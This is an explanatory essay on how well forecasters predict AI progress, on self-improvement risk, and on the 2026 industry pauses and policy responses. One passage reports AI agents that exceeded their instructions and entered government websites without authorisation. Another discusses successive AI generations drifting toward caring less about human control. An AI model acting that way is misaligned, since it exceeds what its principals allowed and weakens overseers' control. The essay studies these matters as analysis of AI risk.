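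Errors may also become more or less common as AI improves. Without repair, if the 0.1% risk shrinks by 1% of itself each generation, the goals have about a 91% chance of being intact after 500 generations. If it grows by 1% of itself each generation, the chance is practically zero. After 50 generations the chances are 96% and 94%, so someone watching the early generations could hardly tell whether the risk was shrinking or growing.

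These percentages cover only whether the goals have changed, and some changes would do little harm. Thorstad gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea, which would count as misaligned even though few people would notice. A change that made a system care much less about human control would be far worse, but the formula counts the two equally. Nobody has measured how often either kind of change occurs from one self-built generation to the next, because no AI has yet built its own successor.

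The number of generations matters as much as the error rate. If each generation needs a new three-month training run, 50 generations take twelve and a half years and 500 take 125. At 99.9% fidelity per generation, the chance of a fault in the first two years would be under 1%, and the main danger would be a fault already present in the system that people built. If each generation takes a day, 500 generations take less than a year and a half.

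## How far ahead forecasters have seen, on AI and in general

Nobody can yet check a forecast about superintelligence, but the target dates of many older forecasts about politics and AI have passed. The best-known study of such forecasts is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which people often cite as proof that experts cannot predict events more than about five years ahead.

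Tetlock found that experts became less accurate as events got further away, and that they had trouble beating well-informed people from other fields. On some topics they also had trouble beating a simple rule that assumes things will keep happening as often as before. But nearly all the questions covered the next one to five years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the project therefore had no data on whether forecasting is futile beyond that.

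Their newer study scores a small set of longer-range forecasts that Tetlock had collected on the side. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered questions about secessions and border changes. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

The study measures error with the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

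| Questions | Cases that changed within 25 years | Average error, specialists | Average error, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 12% | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 23% | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists beat even a formula that was given in advance the actual frequency of such changes. When they thought a country was more likely than not to declare itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters. On borders, both groups beat the formula, but specialists did no better than the others, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast as on nuclear questions the further ahead they forecast.

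Some people could forecast 25 years ahead on some questions, but Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they made this easier by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They chose topics where change is slow, whereas AI progress during a takeoff would be extremely fast. The study also included few nuclear specialists, only 4 among the 1988 forecasters and 11 among the 1997 ones.

Most other long-range forecasts are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many were too imprecise or depended on information that is no longer available. For example, a 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast gave no margin of error, so it is unclear whether to count it as correct.

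### Events that have never happened

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which nobody had done since 1945. Nuclear specialists put it at 11% within 25 years, and the others put it at 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened in the first ten years, the specialists' average error would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73. Forecasters who give a disaster a lower probability than others do will score better every year until it happens, so a good record does not show whether their lower estimate was right.

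Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. That rate depends on what they count as similar. The 12% for nuclear weapons comes from five changes in 42 questions, which covered only plausible candidates. If the researchers had asked about all 200 or so countries in both years, the same five changes would have given a base rate of just over 1%.

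This problem is much worse for an event without precedent. According to a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has failed to happen in *n* attempts, the chance that it also fails to happen in the next *m* is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI for about 70 years. If each year counts as one attempt, the chance of success in the next two years is 1 − 71/73, or just under 3%. A forecaster could instead count each unit of computing as an attempt. Computing power for AI has been tripling each year, and if that continues, the total ever used will be about nine times as large in two years. The same calculation then gives a chance of roughly 1 − 1/9, or 89%.

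Both calculations use the same fact, that nobody has succeeded yet. They show why two careful people can start with such different estimates, though it would be a mistake to trust either figure. A forecaster could also compare automated AI research with earlier research tools, such as computers, which helped engineers design better computers without causing an intelligence explosion. Or they could compare it with the arrival of human beings, which has happened only once.

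### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity, including AI. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
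| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes are not independent, because a general improvement in language models makes all of them more likely. The superforecasters' underestimates are therefore closer to one large error than to four separate ones. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen.

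The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply too conservative about technology in general. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did, and superforecasters expected 32 times as much.

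Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

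### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared his own forecasts and those of several groups with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers had underestimated it less, while company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
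| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

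Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel on the first two rows, so the typical forecast was even further off than his. Only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of 60% or more on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro even by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

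The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, 30 years away. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

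Other groups did little better. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. In the summer of 2026, months before OpenAI published the solution, leading forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would do it that year (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). These forecasters included AI forecasting systems, which now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", though some experts see no problem to explain.

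There are reasons to doubt that forecasters always underestimate AI. Todd's measures rose together, so they provide far fewer independent pieces of evidence than their number suggests. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's own revenue forecast for the end of 2026 may turn out too high. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their timing "just right" overall. But the newsletter Planned Obsolescence concluded in 2023 that language models had surprised most experts. Someone who now moves every AI forecast earlier is relying mostly on the past few years.

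### Company leaders

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Fortune (2025) reported that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, expected 20 to 30%.

Amodei's forecast was too early. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that AI was not writing 90% of the code even at Anthropic. By January 2026, however, prominent engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said they no longer wrote code themselves, according to Fortune (2026). Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), whose writer had saved the prediction for a year expecting to laugh at it, concluded that Amodei had only oversimplified. Krishna's more cautious number has proved less accurate than Amodei's, at least for AI companies.

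Elon Musk's forecasts have a weaker record. In April 2024, he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026, he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) observes in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that this is much the same forecast with a later date. The predicted date was about 20 months away in the first forecast and 16 months away in the second.

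Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. That range fits Amodei's forecast about code, but for longer forecasts, a factor of three makes the range very wide. Musk's 20 months becomes a range from the end of 2025 to April 2029, so his prediction would still count as open.

In a newer forecast, from January 2026, Amodei said AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering end to end. Less than two months of that period remain. There is reason to doubt the forecast, because in October people at Google DeepMind still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

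### Where extending a trend worked

Some forecasters predicted AI progress in 2025 very well. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, collected forecasts from 421 people, many of whom were early in AI careers and expected very powerful AI soon. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
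| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

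The starting figures include scores from o3, an OpenAI model announced in December 2024, wherever it had set a new record. Some forecasters had not seen those scores when they answered.

The forecasts were good for most benchmarks and poor for revenue and public opinion. Benchmarks had recent scores that people could extend. Revenue had a trend too, and many respondents seem to have assumed that it would keep growing two- or threefold a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. The starting figure was also out of date, but even from a better one, $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have given only $19.2 billion.

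Extending a trend has also worked over longer periods. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extend trends had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, which is about when it happened.

This method works without any theory of how chips, data and research produce a better model, as long as those inputs keep growing steadily, as they did for years.

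Forecasters can still choose the wrong scale. Todd says he failed to appreciate that early in a benchmark's life, going from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects two more percentage points each time will predict progress that is far too slow. For a one-off event, such as the solution of a famous problem, there may be no trend to extrapolate. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, which benchmarks contain, and new insights.

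### When the trend bends

AI progress has already sped up once while forecasters were tracking it, when reasoning models appeared in 2024. In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to its old pace, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two. He had corrected this by the end of 2025, well over a year after the change began.

Even then, the shape of the new trend was uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined four measures of AI progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the earlier data on each measure and tested how well they predicted the later data. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for older models. But several accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate. On the fourth measure, an unusual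 coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, progress had not sped up.

A straight line and a hyperbola can look alike over six months of test data and still give very different forecasts for 2029. How well a curve fits past scores is therefore a poor guide to whether to trust its forecast.

Forecasters faced the same difficulty in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared to represent six months of progress in two. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell, but leaned towards explaining the jump as a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. He estimated that an intelligence explosion was three to four years away if the existing trend continued, and one to two if progress was accelerating. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, found that the company was probably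 improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, so even a careful observer like Todd had been unable to recognise the change about half a year after it began.

Past scores also give little guidance on whose view of the longer term to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. Specialists did do better than superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions. They gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, while superforecasters gave 1%. The specialists' better record is some reason to prefer the 9%, but it is based on only a handful of related questions.

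The best evidence that forecasters can keep their skill when the status quo changes comes from the nuclear specialists. India, Pakistan and North Korea departed from the status quo when they tested weapons and declared themselves nuclear powers, and specialists gave higher probabilities than other people did to the changes that happened. They presumably knew something about what leads a country to build a bomb. The equivalent for AI would be knowing how research effort turns into better AI once machines do the research, but estimates of *r* are still too uncertain to provide that knowledge.

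Some forecasters reasoned from the feedback loop instead of extrapolating a trend, with mixed results. *AI 2027* predicted an acceleration, and measurable progress has run at about 75% of the pace it described. But a later model from the same team gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as the team inferred from METR's assessment.

Questions about the period after automation are also conditional on AI taking over AI research. Alexander reports that about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing them on *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position after changing one thing. Nobody can replay the arrival of automated AI research, so forecasters will have only one result to learn from, too late to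 improve their forecasts of it.

Forecasters have often predicted AI benchmark results well about one year ahead and badly two or three years ahead. If their accuracy depends on how much AI changes in between, rather than on how much time passes, faster progress will shorten how far ahead they can predict. A one-year horizon would become six months at twice the old pace and about five weeks at ten times. The expert panel that put AGI around 2050 took three weeks to collect its answers, which would use up more than half of a five-week horizon.

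## Decisions by governments, companies and the public

Even exact knowledge of what AI could do by 2028 would not be enough to predict whether companies would choose to build it or governments would let them. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that forecasters are much worse at predicting these decisions than at predicting technical progress, and that the decisions now matter more. The best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations by extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs and taking the results seriously, even when they sounded like science fiction. Nardo thinks that politics had little effect on AI until the middle of 2026, and that forecasters cannot use such graphs to predict whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, or how the public will react to an accident.

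Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the coming years. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents. He was roughly right about the size of the largest training run in 2024 and about when revenue would pay for such runs. He also predicted that chatbots would talk about their feelings and that companies would shape what the chatbots said.

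His wrong predictions were mostly political and cultural. He expected a big surge in AI propaganda, an internet split into ideological camps, censorship and personalised feeds that sorted people into bubbles, and AI that changed people's political views. Nardo also cites the failed prediction in *AI 2027* that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026.

These cases support the argument only weakly. Nardo lists five successes, mostly technical, and four failures, mostly not. If the topic made no difference, the chance of a perfect split, with every success technical and every failure non-technical, would be 1 in 126. But all four failures follow from overestimating how much AI would influence what people read and believe. If they count as one error, the chance is 1 in 6, and adding the error about China as a second failure makes it 1 in 21. The successes overlap too, and Kokotajlo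 wrote or co-wrote both forecasts, so the evidence is mostly about one person.

The categories are also debatable. Revenue is an economic matter, and how well AI persuades people depends partly on its capabilities. If persuasion counts as technical, the split is no longer perfect.

Forecasters in the AI Digest survey did well on benchmarks and badly on public opinion, as Nardo would expect. But nuclear specialists did fairly well at predicting political decisions up to 25 years ahead, and almost everyone failed to predict when AI would solve a famous mathematical problem. This suggests that the important difference may be between steady changes and one-off events, in technology as well as politics. Nardo's conclusion would still hold, since a decision to pause AI development is a one-off event.

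Nardo also points out that *AI 2027* was less precise than the 2021 story, although a team spent months on it and looked only two years ahead. This is weaker evidence, because the 2021 story's precision doesn't show that Kokotajlo was less uncertain when he wrote it. He wrote it over a weekend as a single account of what would happen and left out his uncertainty.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

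Most forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 or 2028 leave out political decisions. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The same post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so the forecast assumes that this advice is not followed. Predicting when such an AI will arrive also requires estimating how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

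If a substantial slowdown happens, nobody can score the forecast, because it was conditional on there not being one. People may also disagree about whether a slowdown was substantial. A two-week pause at one company presumably would not count and a five-year international ban would, but many possible slowdowns fall between these.

Making a forecast conditional on no slowdown also affects the probability itself. Governments and companies are most likely to slow down when AI is advancing alarmingly fast, so the futures without a slowdown include more than their share of those in which AI turned out to be less impressive. A forecaster who allows for this should give a lower probability than one who asks how soon AI would arrive if nobody could slow it down.

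### Slowdowns in the second half of 2026

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its development for two weeks, its first pause over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company had judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy required a pause at that level.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On 28 September the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't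 quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

Rival companies also began to discuss slowing down together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a coordinated pause at a staff meeting, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). That weekend, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a call for the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, though Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia had already dissented (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI.

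On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

In June, according to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. On 3 December they agreed on the first deadlines. Each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will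 hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Hiring an auditor also does not slow down training. The accord matters more for the government action it could lead to. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding. If auditors found a serious problem, the government would also have a reason to step in.

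Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. The chance of a legally required slowdown therefore rose mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, which models of AI progress could not have predicted.

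So far, the companies' slowdowns have been short and partial. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. But OpenAI had never paused development over safety before August, and within two months it had done so twice and shelved a model. Forecasters would be making a substantial assumption if they ruled out a larger slowdown in 2027.

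### What a six-week delay is worth

Using its model, the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The estimate is so small because it assumes that research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's researchers can still use their existing models to test ideas and improve algorithms. They can apply whatever they find to the training run when it starts in January, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

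Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company can give up much of its lead while barely changing the date on which dangerous AI arrives. The delay's effect on Anthropic is also somewhat uncertain. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished training a model and would have spent the time refining it anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a trick.

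A delay repeated with every new model has more effect than a single delay. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model for AI research, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimated how such waits would affect the timing of two milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model from Lifland's group to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives.

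| Wait before each new model helps with AI research | Delay to superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures assume that the wait applies throughout takeoff and, for the longer version, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises the 14-day version, comparing it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand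 Canyon.

Limits on computing power would do more to slow AI development. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies spend at most 15% of their computing power on making AI more capable, with an independent auditor checking the figures. In their example, a company initially uses 64% for this purpose. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

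All these estimates come from one group or its model. The group says the model had recently underestimated how much AI was speeding up research. If it still does, it may also underestimate how much progress a company can make while its newest model is not in use. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the number of days estimated for each.

### Warnings that change the outcome

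Forecasts of superintelligence can affect when it arrives, because the people building it read them.

A forecast of superintelligence can turn out wrong because it persuades people to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Their reason was a forecast that the companies might be close to automating AI research. The AI Futures Project goes further and now proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If the world took that advice, superintelligence would not arrive in 2027. Critics could then say that the group had been wrong again, and it would be hard to tell whether the warning had worked or had been a false alarm.

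How people respond to a warning also depends on who gives it. Anthropic suggested in June that AI might be able to improve itself within two years and called on companies to slow or pause development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier. Readers who suspect a commercial motive are less likely to act on a warning, even if it is accurate.

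The same forecast can instead speed up a race. If superintelligence is two years away and the first to build it gains an enormous advantage, a company or country has a strong reason to get there first. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave the example of a company that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. To that company, stopping alone looks worse than continuing. But if each of two companies believes this about itself, both will race, and at least one of them is wrong about which company is safer. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that Anthropic's effort to stay in the lead encourages others to race.

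Slowing down may shrink the US lead over China less than people fear. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that it would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable technology to steal. This helps only if Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. Lifland also thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the US lead, so a long enough slowdown would probably need China's agreement.

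### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the parts fit together. Suppose superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 if there is no coordinated pause, and a 10% chance if there is one. A coordinated pause could work roughly as *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops certain work, other developers stop related work, and they all resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. If *p* is the chance of a pause, the overall chance of superintelligence by the end of 2029 is

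60% × (1 − *p*) + 10% × *p* = 60% − 50% × *p*.

| Chance of a coordinated pause | Overall chance of superintelligence by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 25% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 75% | 22.5% |

Two forecasters who agree on every technical question could therefore give 55% and 22.5% because they disagree about politics. If a forecaster puts the chance of a pause at 25%, raising it to 40% changes the overall figure as much as cutting the 60% to 50%. Forecasters have spent years refining numbers like the 60% and far less time estimating the chance of a pause.

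The 10% is based on a long pause. If a pause delayed everything by one year, the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2029 would equal the chance by the end of 2028 without a pause. If that were 45%, even a pause that was certain to happen would lower the overall figure only from 60% to 45%. A delay of two or three days would hardly change it.

The example can also include the effect of the forecast itself. Suppose governments take forecasts seriously, so that the chance of a pause is always four-fifths of the published chance of superintelligence. A forecaster who publishes 60% raises the chance of a pause to 48%, which lowers the true chance of superintelligence to 36%. If the forecaster published 36% instead, people would worry less, the chance of a pause would fall to about 29%, and the true chance of superintelligence would be about 46%. Only a forecast of about 43% would still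 be correct after people reacted to it.

To estimate the overall chance of superintelligence, a forecaster has to know how strongly people will react to warnings, and whether they will pause or race. Suppose a new warning raises the chance of a pause from 20% to 40%, but also makes companies race harder until a pause begins, so that the chance of superintelligence without a pause rises from 60% to 75%. If the chance with a pause stays at 10%, the overall chance falls only from 50% to 49%. Anyone who looked only at the overall chance would miss that a pause had become twice as likely and the future without one considerably more dangerous.

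## What can still be forecast, and how to plan

Even if nobody can reliably estimate the probability of superintelligence by 2029, governments and companies still have to decide what to do before then. Some economists think their ordinary tools will keep working after AI takes over AI research. Some sceptics don't expect a break that would require new tools. Others argue that it is possible to prepare well without much detailed prediction.

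### Economics and physical limits

Robin Hanson, who argued in 1998 that the future gets gradually harder to foresee, later tried to show how much of it we can still forecast. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he assumed that people will learn to copy human brains into computers before they find another route to human-level AI. He then applied standard economics and other social science to a society of these copies, which he called ems.

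Hanson used supply and demand to predict what ems would earn. If an hour of an em's work costs $2 in hardware and electricity and employers pay $50 for it, owners will keep making copies until the wage falls close to $2. He also predicted that most ems would be copies of a few hundred very productive people, that ordinary humans would live on investments instead of wages, and that the economy might double every month or so.

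The wage argument works for any AI that its owner can copy, provided that many owners compete. Much of the rest of Hanson's analysis applies poorly to superintelligence. He could assume that brain copies, or ems, want roughly what people want, because ems are close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity. He also started from the assumption that ems would arrive before language models did, which proved wrong.

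Genewein and colleagues offer a price forecast that needs less theory. They estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed job by at least a factor of four each year. At a fourfold drop each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This only requires today's abilities to get cheaper, so it could happen even if the best AI stopped improving. But the trend might end after five years, and competition in fields like cyber-defence might force people to keep buying the most expensive models.

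Physics sets limits that no intelligence can get around, although some of them are very loose. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth receives about 174,000 trillion watts of sunlight. Energy use can double only about 13 times before it equals all the sunlight reaching the planet, and waste heat would cause serious trouble well before that. Thirteen doublings would take about four centuries at one every 30 years, but only about a year at one a month, so this limit, though certain, rules out little in the first months of a takeoff.

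Manufacturing sets tighter limits in the short run. If robots need a year to build a second factory like the one they work in, one factory can become at most eight in three years, however capable the software is.

It is harder to say how much physical experiments will slow science as a whole. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought researchers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that a century's worth of technological progress will probably happen within a decade of AI matching human researchers, if nobody agrees to slow down. To allow for experiments, they treat research as 70% thinking and 30% physical labour and equipment. If the physical part stays fixed, speeding up progress tenfold takes about 80 times as much thinking, compared with 22 times if thinking were all that mattered. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-millionfold over the decade,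 far more than the 80 times needed.

However, their formula assumes that thinking can replace physical work without limit. If 30% of research were physical work that nobody could speed up or do without, progress could never go more than 3.3 times as fast, and a century of progress would take at least thirty years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments, and that in other fields AI could reanalyse old data, run simulations and design much better experiments. Long drug trials will therefore stay long, but predicting that technology in general will stay slow is much riskier.

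### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI is heading for such a break. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet and argued against treating it as something like a separate species. They still expect large effects, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

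People who expect gradual change do so mainly because an invention affects society only after people have turned it into products, adopted them and reorganised their work around them. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. If AI follows the same pattern, people will have time to see its effects and respond, even if they failed to predict them.

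In *What will be left for us to work on?*, presented at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that this framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. That is a large exception, because the AI Futures Project expects exactly this kind of discontinuity, and the history of electricity can't rule it out. Narayanan said he takes recursive self-improvement seriously but isn't very worried about it, and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

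Narayanan gave more specific reasons in a note on Anthropic's figures for how much of its work AI performs. He distinguishes delegating a task to AI, automating the task, automating a whole process, making progress faster, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. None of these stages guarantees the next. If each of the five steps between stages were 80% likely, given the one before, the chance of getting from the first stage to the last would be about 33%.

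Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they deliver software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Companies also still need engineers. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task. People would keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify, so they would remain a bottleneck even if AI did every task.

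He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and comes up with similar ideas.

This is a good answer to figures on how much code AI writes, but a weaker one to METR's assessment, which looked at how fast Anthropic's models improved. That is much closer to the goal of the research than lines of code are. Narayanan can reply that true progress is clear only in retrospect and that companies may be optimising for the wrong thing. If he is right, nobody could settle the matter in the next year or two. His prediction about tasks is easier to check. In Anthropic's figures, the share at the highest level of automation is still 0%. If it approaches 100% and people still limit the pace, that will be strong evidence for his view.

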